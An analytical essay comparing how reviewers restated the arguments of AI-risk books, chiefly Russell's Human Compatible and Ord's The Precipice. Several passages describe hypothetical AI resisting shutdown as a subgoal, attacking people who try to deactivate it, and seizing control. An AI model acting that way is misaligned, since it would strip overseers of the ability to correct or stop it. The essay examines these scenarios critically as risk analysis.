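# Popular books on AI risk: did reviewers and readers restate their arguments accurately?

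## The argument the books carry, and how a restatement is checked

Since 2019 several trade books have argued to general readers that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Four of the best known are *Human Compatible* by Stuart Russell, *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, *The Alignment Problem* by Brian Christian, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Many people know such books only through a review, a headline or a friend's summary. A restatement is a reviewer's or reader's own account of what a book claims, and its fidelity is how closely it matches the claim in the book. When fidelity is low, people may reject a claim the book doesn't make. For instance, someone who dismisses the fear that machines will come to hate people has not addressed Russell's argument, in which a machine does harm by achieving the objective its makers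 gave it.

### The four books

Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote *Human Compatible* for a general audience, though he also hopes to make AI specialists rethink their assumptions. Viking published the book in the United States in October 2019, and Allen Lane published it in Britain. Roughly half of it, chapters 5 to 10, deals with very capable machines escaping human control and how to prevent this. Those chapters take up about 125 of the 256 pages before the appendices in the Penguin paperback. Including chapter 4, on deliberate misuse, raises the share to three-fifths.

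Ord is an Oxford philosopher who has advised the British Prime Minister's Office and the US National Intelligence Council. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) covers the whole range of threats to humanity's future, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The book is 480 pages long, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the main text takes up only about 250 of them, and the rest are notes, references and appendices. Ord considers AI the largest single risk, but his section on it runs to 13 pages, about a twentieth of the main text. A contributor to the forum LessWrong reproduced the whole section in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*.

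How much of Christian's *The Alignment Problem* is about AI risk depends on what counts as AI risk. Christian is an American writer on science and technology, and Norton published the book in October 2020. According to a review in a journal of psychiatry and law, it grew out of hundreds of conversations with researchers. The publisher's description opens with software that screens job applicants and algorithms that inform bail and parole decisions, while the cover copy refers to "ethical and potentially existential risks". Nearly the whole book is about AI risk if the term covers any system that departs from its makers' intentions, but a much smaller part is if the term means catastrophe.

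Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wrote a 256-page book entirely about the danger from superintelligence, meaning an AI system that exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. They wrote it for the widest possible public because they want political leaders, scientists and everybody else to speak up. Little, Brown published it in September 2025, and it was on the New York Times best-seller list within weeks.

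How much of a book is about AI affects what one can fairly expect of a reviewer. A short review of *The Precipice* could give AI a single sentence and still describe the book honestly, but no review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could do the same.

### The argument they partly share

The books' common argument starts with what makes a machine capable. According to the definition Russell finds at the root of AI, a machine is more intelligent the more likely its behaviour is to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. People supply an objective, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model and finds it well outside AI too. Engineers design autopilots to minimise a cost function, and statisticians design learning algorithms to minimise expected error.

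A machine can cause harm that nobody intended when its objective differs from what people want. Russell's example is the software that selects what users see on social media, which companies typically design to maximise the chance of a click. Such software can raise its score by learning what each user likes, but also by changing the user, because people whose tastes are more predictable are easier to serve, and people with more extreme politics tend to be more predictable. Russell blames this process for a good deal of recent political history, which is a large empirical claim and open to challenge. The example supports his argument even for a reader who rejects that claim, because it only has to show that a simple program with a slightly wrong objective could have effects that nobody asked for.

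Christian describes the same gap with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who conjures an obedient force, gives it instructions and then finds that they were incomplete. In a passage that the study guide publisher SuperSummary reproduces, he defines the alignment problem as how to make machine-learning systems capture human norms, understand what people mean and do what people want. Alignment therefore means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend.

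The books argue that a faulty objective becomes a serious problem when a system is more capable, because people can't easily notice the fault and correct it as they otherwise would. Russell traces the point to the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1960, having just seen a draughts program learn to beat its author, Wiener warned that people who use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire. Russell writes that if the wrong objective is put into a machine more intelligent than its makers, "it will achieve the objective, and we lose". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest to a game of chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human player, because a person can be confident of losing without being able to predict the moves.

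A reader can accept some of these steps and reject others, or accept all of them and still think catastrophe unlikely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which cites both Russell and Ord among those who hold the worry, shows this explicitly. Carlsmith divided the case into six premises, the last two being that the problem would grow until humanity lost all power and that this would be an existential catastrophe. He gave each premise a credence, his degree of belief stated as a probability, and together these implied about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, about a year after making the report public, he raised the figure to more than 10%. His estimate had at least doubled while the premises stayed the same, which is a good reason to check what an author claims separately from how firmly the author claims it.

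The four books differ on nearly every other point, so an accurate restatement of one can misstate another. Russell and Christian mainly blame objectives or instructions that people get wrong, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can choose a system's goals with present methods, because training produces goals that its makers did not specify and cannot read. Ord, in the extract Nautilus printed as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, links the most plausible existential risk to success in building agents more intelligent than we are, whereas Christian begins with systems already in use. Yudkowsky and Soares fear human extinction, while Ord fears existential catastrophe, the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, of which extinction is one form. Russell wants to rebuild AI so that machines remain uncertain about human objectives and therefore accept correction,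 but Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to large-scale general AI development.

### Why fidelity became a worry

The term "fidelity" comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and in which Ord was an early figure. In *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, written for the Centre for Effective Altruism, Vaughan (2017) compared the spread of the movement's ideas to the telephone game, in which a message changes as children whisper it down a line. He thought that in real life people were more likely to lose the context and come away with a similar but different idea than with a garbled one. His examples of what the movement heard back included the claim that effective altruism is about earning as much as possible and giving it to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

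Vaughan judged a medium by its breadth (how many ideas it has room for), depth (how much nuance it allows for each), environment (whether people change their minds in that setting) and feedback (whether the speaker can adjust the message after seeing how listeners take it). A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long private conversation does well. Based on these criteria, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Models of Community Building* recommends moving away from the mass media and towards meetings in person and detailed research pieces. Vaughan also favoured books.

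The model is an analogy with well-chosen anecdotes, and Vaughan measured nothing. It also ranks media but not the seriousness of the errors in a summary. A reader can still come away with a true belief when a summary omits a lot of nuance, but omitting a single "if" can make that belief false.

### Five parts of a claim

Judging particular restatements therefore takes something finer than a scale from low to high. A claim about AI risk has five parts:

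- condition: what must be built, and how;
- mechanism: why harm follows;
- outcome: what the harm is;
- confidence: how likely the author thinks it;
- remedy: what the author wants done.

Shortening an argument means leaving out a part or giving it in fewer words. Distorting it means changing a part, and disagreeing with it means reporting the part accurately and then disputing it. For example, someone who wrote only that Russell fears machines pursuing badly chosen objectives would be shortening the argument of *Human Compatible* correctly. Someone who wrote that Russell expects machines to become conscious and rebel would be distorting it, because that replaces his mechanism with a different one. A critic who reported the argument about objectives accurately and answered that no machine will ever be clever enough for it to matter would be disagreeing with Russell without misrepresenting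 him, whether or not the critic was right about AI.

Many distortions are harmless. A distortion is serious if someone who had read only the restatement would form a false belief about the cause, condition, outcome, likelihood or remedy that the book gives. A short notice that omits Russell's proposed remedy leaves its reader uninformed about the remedy but doesn't distort the book. An omission becomes a distortion when it changes the meaning of the remaining words, as when a critic drops the condition from a conditional prediction.

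### The method tried on a headline

Vaughan's example is a convenient test because the idea, the headline, the article and several replies are all public. On 31 May 2013 The Washington Post published an article by Dylan Matthews headlined "Join Wall Street. Save the world." Matthews profiled Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old programmer who had joined a high-frequency trading firm so he could give away much of what he earned, mostly to a charity that supplies malaria nets.

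The idea behind Trigg's choice is called earning to give. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation founded by the philosopher William MacAskill and his former student Benjamin Todd, sets it out in full in *Earning to give*. A person earns to give by taking a better-paid job than they otherwise would, one they believe to be harmless or beneficial, and donating a large share of their salary, typically 20 to 50 per cent, to highly effective organisations. Because this is advice and not a warning, the outcome is a benefit and the remedy is the recommended action.

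| Part | Full idea | Headline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The person suits a higher-paid, harmless job and has no equally good way to help directly | None | Changed: the advice now covers everyone |
| Mechanism | Donations pay for other people's effective work | No mention of giving | Left out |
| Outcome | Possibly a larger contribution than the same person's direct work would make | The world saved | Inflated, though few would take it literally |
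| Confidence | The best choice for some people | A flat instruction | Changed |
| Remedy | Consider a higher-earning career among other options, finance being one | Go into finance | Changed |

The headline leaves out the mechanism, the giving, which is the whole point, but a reader who sees only those six words is more likely to be puzzled by the omission than misled. The faults in the condition and remedy are more serious, because such a reader would take the advice to be that people in general should go into finance. People did make this mistake. In its reply, "80,000 Hours in the Washington Post!", 80,000 Hours listed among the most widespread misunderstandings the belief that it considered earning to give typically the best career, when it thought so only for a fraction of people. The reply does not show that the headline caused the belief, which the organisation had been correcting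 for some time.

Matthews's article is more accurate than its headline. He uses figures to explain how earning to give works: the malaria charity estimates that it saves a life for about $2,500, and an analyst at Trigg's firm can earn well over $100,000 a year. He also includes the caveat the headline omits, that neither MacAskill nor Ord (the same Ord, then known for his own giving pledge) thinks earning to give is the best choice for all or even most people. A few lines later he gives his own opinion that no alternative career has results as immediate, obvious and large. This is in tension with the caveat, but it does not misreport what MacAskill and Ord believe.

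The verdict on the headline also depends on which text counts as the original. Earlier that year MacAskill had written Quartz's *To save the world, don’t get a job at a charity*, whose headline goes on to recommend Wall Street, and in the article he concluded that it is better to earn a lot and give much of it away. The radio programme The Takeaway's *Want to Give Back?* (2013) summarised his case in a few paragraphs and kept some reasoning that the Post headline lacks: whoever would otherwise take the Wall Street job is unlikely to donate half the salary. The headline is a fair summary of what MacAskill was saying in early 2013, but it would look like a distortion of the later, more careful guide from 80,000 Hours. Vaughan conceded part of this when he wrote that early promoters had given the press a simplistic version. A book is a more stable standard than a movement's changing advice,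 but books can change too. Russell added an afterword to *Human Compatible* in 2023, and reviewers from 2019 should not be held to it.

The responses to Matthews's article show how easily a disagreement can be mistaken for a misreading. David Brooks objected in the New York Times that people who take a job only for the money will gradually come to resemble their colleagues. He understood the proposal but thought it dangerous, and 80,000 Hours offered counter-arguments while conceding that his worry was fair. Reihan Salam, in National Review, linked Trigg's choice to the conservative view that private action generally matters more than politics. 80,000 Hours replied that its members also favour political solutions, so its complaint was about what they believed, though its word alone does not settle the matter because it was judging its own case. Mic's *You Don't Need to Join Wall Street to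 "Save The World"* mixed disagreement with misreading when it challenged the "implicit assumption" that giving as much money as possible is the best route for intelligent young people. That assumption is a reasonable target if it is Matthews's, but the criticism is a distortion if readers attribute the assumption to MacAskill or Ord.

Some errors matter much less. The University of Notre Dame's Ethics at Work site, in its summary of Matthews's *Join Wall Street. Save the World*, calls Trigg a hedge fund manager when he was a programmer, but it gets his reasoning right, so it misleads readers only about his job. Corrections can also go too far. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research* records that after the organisation had spent years playing down earning to give, some people concluded that it thought the option was bad for almost everyone. The test therefore has to catch restatements that make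 a claim too weak as well as those that make it too strong.

### What reviews can show

Reviewers are not a random sample of readers, because editors pick them for their expertise, prose or known opinions. They also write for publications with their own politics and house styles. A set of reviews therefore shows which versions of an argument reached print, but not what the public understood.

Headlines need to be judged separately from reviews because the reviewer often did not write them. A misleading headline can still do damage, since many people read nothing else, but an editor may be at fault. Quotations in advertisements are even weaker evidence of what a reviewer thought. The page announcing Russell's *Human Compatible* quotes *Nature* as saying that the book marks "a major stride in AI studies", but the *Nature* reviewer, David Leslie, also wrote that Russell had failed to convince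 him that a second intelligent species would ever arrive.

We cannot judge a paywalled review when only its opening is visible. In the Post article, the decisive qualification comes only after Trigg's story, a philosophical parable, an account of GiveWell and a comparison of bankers' incomes. Anyone who stopped at the first screen would have wrongly accused Matthews of distortion.

If seven out of ten reviews of a book restate its argument with the condition intact, that proportion can't be used to estimate how many of the book's readers would do the same.

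## Human Compatible (2019): how reviewers restated the case against fixed objectives

Three years before *Human Compatible* appeared, Russell complained in print that a colleague had misreported Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had argued in the book that machines far cleverer than people could cause an existential catastrophe. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, responded in MIT Technology Review with an article called "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He objected that Bostrom's main data on when human-level AI would arrive came from surveys of researchers, and he offered a survey of his own.

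AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the American Association for AI, on Etzioni's behalf, asked 193 of its fellows a single question: when did they think "we will achieve Superintelligence"? Eighty replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

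Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They said Bostrom's argument was about why a superintelligent system might have arbitrarily bad consequences, and why people should start work on the problem long before anyone can build one. Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. If Dafoe and Russell are right, Etzioni turned a claim about what would follow if people built such a machine into a forecast that they soon would, and then refuted the forecast.

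Dafoe and Russell were not neutral, since Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and resented being counted among the unworried. But the wording of the question supports them, because it concerns dates and does not mention harm. Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also overstated the survey's results when they suggested that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Those experts expected it some day, which is a weaker belief. In a response printed under the reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not withdraw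 his reading of the survey.

### Russell's claim, part by part

Russell's argument has a condition that is easy to miss. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an IEEE Spectrum article based on a chapter of the book, he wrote that AI research could well be catastrophic if it succeeds "in its current form". By this he meant the standard model, with its fixed objectives, so his claim did not cover every possible superintelligent machine.

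The danger comes from machines that competently pursue an objective people could not specify completely, not from malice or consciousness. The Lowdown Blog (2019) reproduces a passage from Russell's New York Times article in which he dismissed Hollywood's "humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans" and added that machines have no objectives except those people give them.

In one of the book's examples, people ask a superintelligent machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. The machine invents a catalyst that makes sea and air react very quickly, which returns the water to its normal chemistry. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so everybody slowly asphyxiates. This happens because the machine's objective covered acidity and left out oxygen, not because of malice or a mistake in the chemistry. Adding a rule about oxygen would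 fix only this plan, because the next one might ruin something else that nobody had thought to list.

Russell argued that people could not rely on switching such a machine off, because it would have foreseen the attempt and taken steps against it. He argued that it would do so even without any wish to live, because it would fail at its objective if somebody turned it off. He feared that people would lose control of the machines for good and, in the worst cases, die.

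Russell was tentative about timing. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the relevant pages in *Russell’s Human Compatible* on Overcoming Bias. Russell called the arrival of superintelligence "inherently unpredictable", gave a personal guess of about eighty years, and noted that this was more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He thought superintelligence could come quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing, but he believed several were, so he was fairly confident of "some breathing space". He judged the risks "neither minimal nor insuperable".

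His remedy rests on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Russell stated in the book that the principles are meant to guide researchers and developers, not to serve as laws for a machine to follow. The distinction matters because they closely resemble Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which fictional engineers build into their robots as commands. Nobody could type Russell's first principle into a machine, because nobody can write down the human preferences it refers to.

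An example shows why the second principle might solve the off-switch problem. Suppose a machine assigns equal probability to an action being worth 10 or -6 to its owner. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (half of 10, less half of 6), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine instead proposes the action and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, which is worth 5 on average. The machine therefore does best by letting the owner decide. This gain comes entirely from the machine's uncertainty, and if it were already certain that the action was worth 10, it would gain nothing by waiting. The calculation also assumes that the owner knows what is good for them and acts on it, which real people often fail to do.

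### Six restatements side by side

Six writers discussed the book at enough length for this comparison. John Gilbey reviewed it in Times Higher Education in December 2019, and Dihal (2020) reviewed it for Physics Today in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responded to Russell in a New York Times opinion article, *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), which did not need to summarise the book as fully as a review would. Hanson, Scott Alexander and a LessWrong contributor wrote for audiences that already followed the subject. Alexander's *Book Review* (2020) appeared in Slate Star Codex, and the LessWrong contributor, who wrote *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, had spent two summers at Russell's research centre.

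| Restatement | Condition and mechanism | Outcome | Timing and confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Kept, with a lack of common sense added | Kept | Changed: a small chance is reason enough | Left out |
| Gilbey on Russell | Changed: the machine has "its own goals" | Kept | Left out | Mentioned, never explained |
| Dihal | Left out | Left out | Kept | Reduced to a few researchers |
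| Overcoming Bias | Kept | Sharpened: everybody dies | Stretched, next to accurate quotations | Kept, minus the uncertainty |
| Slate Star Codex | Kept, apart from one mention of malice | Kept | Softened | Kept in detail |
| *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* | Kept briefly | Kept briefly | Left out | Kept in detail |

### Malice, and goals of its own

Alexander describes the mechanism correctly for most of a long review. He reports Russell's view that present-day systems cause trouble by doing what people tell them instead of what people want, and that future systems will have the same problem. But when he explains why nobody could simply switch off a superintelligent machine, he says that a "truly malicious" AI will hide its malice and stop people from switching it off. Russell's argument doesn't depend on malice, and the difference matters because a reader could reply that engineers should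 just not build malicious machines. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, had said much the same (AIs won't have destructive emotions unless people build them in), and Russell was arguing against him. The slip probably does little damage, because Alexander later describes a paperclip-making machine that attacks the people trying to deactivate it, since deactivation would mean fewer paperclips.

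Russell's own wording made it easier for someone reading quickly to think he was describing frightened or power-hungry robots. In answering LeCun, he wrote that "the machine is going to have those emotions anyway, as subgoals" of whatever objective people build in. He meant that self-preservation is useful for nearly any task.

Gilbey changed Russell's argument more fundamentally. He wrote that Russell's analysis hinges on whether an artificial intelligence will support humanity's ambitions or "inevitably focus on reinforcing its own goals" and so out-evolve us. The natural reading is that the machine develops these goals itself, though Gilbey never says where they come from, and the phrase could also cover objectives that somebody installed. Somebody who knew only his review would blame goals the machine had developed, whereas Russell blames the objectives its designers gave it. The distortion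 is serious because it misidentifies the cause, even though the rest of the review is friendly and the outcome it describes (human endeavour becoming irrelevant) is close to what Russell feared.

Dihal's review in Physics Today omits the argument about fixed objectives. She praises Russell's explanations and reports that he shows how to make superintelligence beneficial, but she doesn't explain why it might not be. She quotes only one relevant sentence, Russell's definition of beneficial machines as those whose actions people can expect to further human aims. She mistakes it for his definition of intelligence and finds it confusing. Russell defines an intelligent machine as one that achieves its own assigned objectives, and his whole case is about the difference between the two definitions. Anyone who merges them would conclude that a more intelligent machine is by definition more helpful,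 which is nearly the opposite of what he argues.

Even a short restatement can be accurate. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, stated the mechanism in one line of his endorsement, which the LessWrong reviewer quotes: "increasingly intelligent machines that do what we ask but not what we really intend". The opening of Library Journal's notice is about as short, but it describes the danger as a possible "conflict between humankind and intelligent machines". This keeps a version of the outcome and omits the cause, leaving readers to supply one from films. *Nature* headed David Leslie's review "Raging robots, hapless humans", although Russell had ruled out rage. An editor may well have chosen the word.

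Reviewers also disagreed about how the book handles AI's present harms. Alexander thought that Russell made deepfakes, biased algorithms and online radicalisation sound worse than the studies warranted, and that only a careful reader would notice Russell's qualifications. He cited recent research finding that YouTube's recommendations do not tend to radicalise viewers, but conceded that older versions may have. Dihal called Russell's treatment of current problems commendable, but wished he had asked whether they deserve the attention that superintelligence gets. Both reviewers criticised Russell's emphasis and evidence without misreporting him.

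### Doubts about superintelligence and common sense

Leslie's doubt about a second intelligent species echoes the wording of The Economist's review of *Superintelligence*, which Russell quotes with approval. Leslie is simply disagreeing, and Russell had already tried to answer this doubt. When a group of AI researchers wrote in a report that superhuman robots were probably impossible, Russell asked what evidence there could be that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He compared the researchers to cancer biologists who suddenly announce that they have always known there would never be a cure. In 2016 Dafoe and Russell cited Lord Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to distrust experts who say something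 will never happen, but it can't show that superintelligence will come, so Leslie could accept it and remain unconvinced.

Mitchell's objection is more interesting because it concerns the mechanism. She accepts for argument's sake that people might build machines with general intelligence, but she thinks human intelligence is one integrated system, in which emotions, biases and a sense of self can't be separated from the rest. She therefore thinks a generally intelligent machine would acquire its goals, like its other qualities, by living in human society, and that its common sense and values would restrain it. She also doubts that it would keep a computer's speed. Here she borrows from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested that a thinking computer might be slow at sums because its conscious level couldn't reach its arithmetic circuits, just as people can't load a grocery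 bill into their neurons.

Russell answers people who expect intelligence to bring good goals with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind could in principle have almost any goal, however intelligent it is. In Russell's example, a self-driving car doesn't start refusing addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that the machine might understand the trouble and still give it no weight, because nobody had included it in the objective.

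I don't think these replies quite answer Mitchell. Taken literally, the orthogonality thesis is about what could exist in principle, while Mitchell is predicting how general intelligence will in fact develop, and she acknowledges that she can't prove her prediction. So the two of them disagree on this point, but neither has misdescribed the other.

Mitchell does change Russell's argument in smaller ways. She uses his example of a machine that is told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. She comments that such a machine would lack humanlike common sense, but on Russell's account it could have common sense and not act on it. She also groups him with Bostrom in the "superintelligentsia", who speculate that a machine with general intelligence would quickly become superintelligent. But the book's wording is conditional in a passage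 that Overcoming Bias quotes ("If an intelligence explosion does occur"), and Alexander noted that Russell was not assuming a very fast takeoff.

The third change is that Mitchell omits Russell's proposal that machines should be unsure of what people want. She quotes his warning about inserting the wrong objective, then objects that inserting any objective will be difficult. Russell wants engineers to stop trying to insert the right objective, partly because he agrees that they can't, but Mitchell's readers would naturally suppose that he wants them to insert it. Leaving out the remedy would normally be harmless in a short article, but here it makes a point the two writers share look like an objection to Russell.

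### The remark at Davos, and other versions of the timing

Dihal opens her review with a story Russell tells in the book about having his own words restated. At a meeting of the World Economic Forum, somebody asked him when superintelligent AI might arrive. He guessed within his children's lifetime, and stressed that the meeting was under Chatham House rules, which forbid attributing remarks to speakers, and that his answer was "strictly off the record". Less than two hours later, the Daily Telegraph had published an article citing him, illustrated with rampaging Terminator robots.

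The story is evidence that the newspaper broke a confidence and chose its pictures badly. It is weaker evidence of misquotation, since the newspaper could have printed Russell's estimate correctly and his complaint, as Dihal relays it, would still stand. Some of what he said at Davos was also public. The World Economic Forum's *A Brave New World?* (2015) lists him as a speaker on 22 January 2015 in a session that was on the record and webcast live. Carter (2015), in *Artificial intelligence future wows Davos elite*, reported for the news agency AFP that day on his account of robots that can do the laundry, and mentioned that the rosy picture came with a warning. Youth Time Magazine, covering a Davos session, reported that he predicted robots would overtake humans "during the near future". If his actual guess was several decades, the magazine's error was much worse than the breach of confidence.

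Terminator-style pictures suggest the wrong mechanism for AI risk, and IEEE Spectrum illustrated Russell's own article with one, a robot hand holding a human skull.

The Daily Telegraph's later interview with Russell gave a better account of the book. The interviewer reported that at least half a dozen significant steps were still to come, that they could come "overnight", and that some prominent researchers thought only five years remained. The interviewer then remarked that this was not long to put safeguards together, which emphasised the shortest forecast, one Russell had attributed to others. But the interview also described the remedy well in one sentence, as machines that do not assume they know precisely what people want and that ask before acting.

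Other readers moved the date later. In *AI and forgetting being human*, a review for the Church Times, Vernon wrote that machines more intelligent than people should worry us even if they are not likely this century. Russell's guess of eighty years from 2019 falls in 2099, just inside the century, with a great deal of uncertainty on either side, so "not likely" is too firm. Vernon did keep the more important point, that the worry doesn't depend on a near date.

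Hanson began by saying that Russell "seems to say that we still have a lot of time". This is more relaxed than Russell's phrase, "some breathing space", though Hanson printed the original beside it and went on to quote Russell's warning that there would be no time left if an intelligence explosion came before anyone had solved the control problem. Hanson mainly disagrees with Russell about what to do with the time. Russell argues that if astronomers detected an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. Hanson answers that astronomers would know what an asteroid is and where it is going, whereas Russell's warning is more like telling people in the year 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. In that case, he thinks, it would be wiser to wait and save resources. The objection has force against detailed planning for distant machines, but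 less against Russell's complaint about fixed objectives, because engineers already build systems with them.

### How much Russell was asking for

Near the end of his chapter on the sceptics, Russell quoted a joke from an earlier piece by Alexander, in which sceptics and believers turn out to hold the same position: nobody should panic or try to ban AI research, and a couple of bright people should start on preliminary work. Alexander repeated the joke in his review of the book and said he couldn't have put it better himself. Dihal presented half of it as the chapter's conclusion, leaving out the symmetry that makes it a joke, and replied that the emphasis should fall on "a few".

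On its own, the joke makes Russell's remedy look tiny. He was asking his whole field to replace the standard model, and told readers of IEEE Spectrum that the foundations of AI need rebuilding. Dihal's version therefore seriously distorts the remedy, though Russell invited this by calling Alexander's summary brilliant. Alexander also softened Russell's claim, writing that Russell was only arguing that AIs will at some point become smarter than humans and "maybe we should worry about this".

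Hanson was the one who noticed the mismatch. After quoting the joke, he wrote that the request is "actually much larger": AI and related fields must soon make a huge and expensive change to their methods. But he then overstated the proposal. In his version, machines must study everything all humans have ever done, infer a single representation of everybody's preferences about everything, and use it for all automated decisions. This leaves out the second principle and makes the proposal sound like a demand for complete knowledge of humanity. The attraction of Russell's idea is that a machine could behave safely while treating its knowledge as incomplete.

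However, Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias covers the question of whose preferences count more fully than most of the other reviews, and it responds to an argument Russell actually made. Russell rejects a machine loyal only to its owner because it would find countless legal ways to benefit the owner at other people's expense. He also recognizes that nobody would buy a perfectly impartial machine, so it would need some loyalty to whoever paid for it. Hanson replies that giving the owner any extra weight would bring back the same problem, and that if nearly everyone had such a machine, the machines could watch one another.

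Gilbey mentions a set of "Principles for Beneficial Machines" without stating any of them, then reports that Russell thinks the solution is likely to be cultural rather than technical. Russell does say this in his last chapter, about the danger that people will hand over the running of civilisation and forget how to do it themselves. Gilbey links the remark to E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, which is about that danger, but he also describes the problem as one of AI "that we have lost the ability to manage". A reader could easily conclude that Russell's solution to the control problem is also cultural, when it is technical.

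Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex gives general readers the fullest account of the remedy. In his example, a machine starts turning his dog into paperclips, and he shouts and lunges for the switch. The machine takes the lunge as evidence that it is moving away from what he wants, so it stays still and lets him turn it off. Alexander also includes Russell's admission that the idea is unfinished. A machine might learn that somebody values paperclips at 80 cents when the truth is 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If it never considered that possibility, no amount of evidence would correct it, but if it considered every possibility, it could never generalise. Russell conceded that there was "no working example" of a system that solves this.

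The LessWrong reviewer summarized Russell's remedy as "reward uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about how valuable different states of the world are, and added his plans for combining many people's preferences and allowing for human irrationality. The main objection is that a machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough, and if its model of human error was wrong, it will by then be confidently wrong. The reviewer thought Russell had answered this only in part, by wanting machines that can add preferences nobody had considered at the start. Another worry was how to make a machine identify the particular human whose preferences it should learn, when nobody knows in advance how it will represent the world.

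The reviewer's preferred alternative was a machine that takes whichever action it predicts a person would rate highest after long thought, arguing that its errors would be less likely to turn it against people. Other LessWrong members doubted that this was much more robust. The reviewer limited the criticism to Russell's agenda as presented in a non-technical book, and suspected that Russell had more to say than the book included.

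## The Precipice (2020): what happened to the one-in-six and one-in-ten estimates

In *The Precipice*, Ord put a number on every danger he discussed, whereas Russell put none on the catastrophe he described in *Human Compatible*. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about one in ten. Most reviewers who gave the one-in-six figure copied it correctly, but several of them gave it as the chance of a different event.

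### What Ord was estimating

Both figures are credences, which Ord kept apart from the scientific evidence. He explained how in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview given in the week of publication to 80,000 Hours, of which he was a trustee. He had given the scientists' own numbers, such as the odds of a large asteroid strike, where he discussed each risk, and had put his subjective estimates in a separate table. He included the table because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a book calling risks serious without saying whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. He warned in its caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For AI, that gives a range of about 3% to 30%. One early reader, posting on a forum for effective altruists, thought even this range sounded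 remarkably certain for such a subject.

Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe covers extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. He wrote that a takeover by an AI system "needn't involve the extinction of humanity". He also dates a catastrophe from the moment when humanity loses its potential, so people could still be alive in 2120 even if the catastrophe had happened decades earlier.

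The one in six is Ord's best guess after allowing for how people are likely to respond to the danger. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these risks, his estimate would be about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, of which people will probably remove one and could remove both if they made a serious effort. He expected near misses to frighten people into action as the technologies matured.

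Ord's one-in-ten estimate is the product of two probabilities. He took from the expert community a roughly 50% chance that people will develop AI agents better than humans at almost every task within the century, and he put the chance that humanity would then lose control of its future at about 20%. He mainly had in mind a system that seizes control. He mentioned other scenarios in the book, including deliberate misuse and a gradual handover of power to machines, but didn't make clear whether the one in ten covers them.

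### How the risks combine

Ord's table of estimates, with the smallest risks grouped together, looks like this:

| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other human-made risks, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.3 together |
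| Natural pandemics; all other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 each | 0.02 together |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

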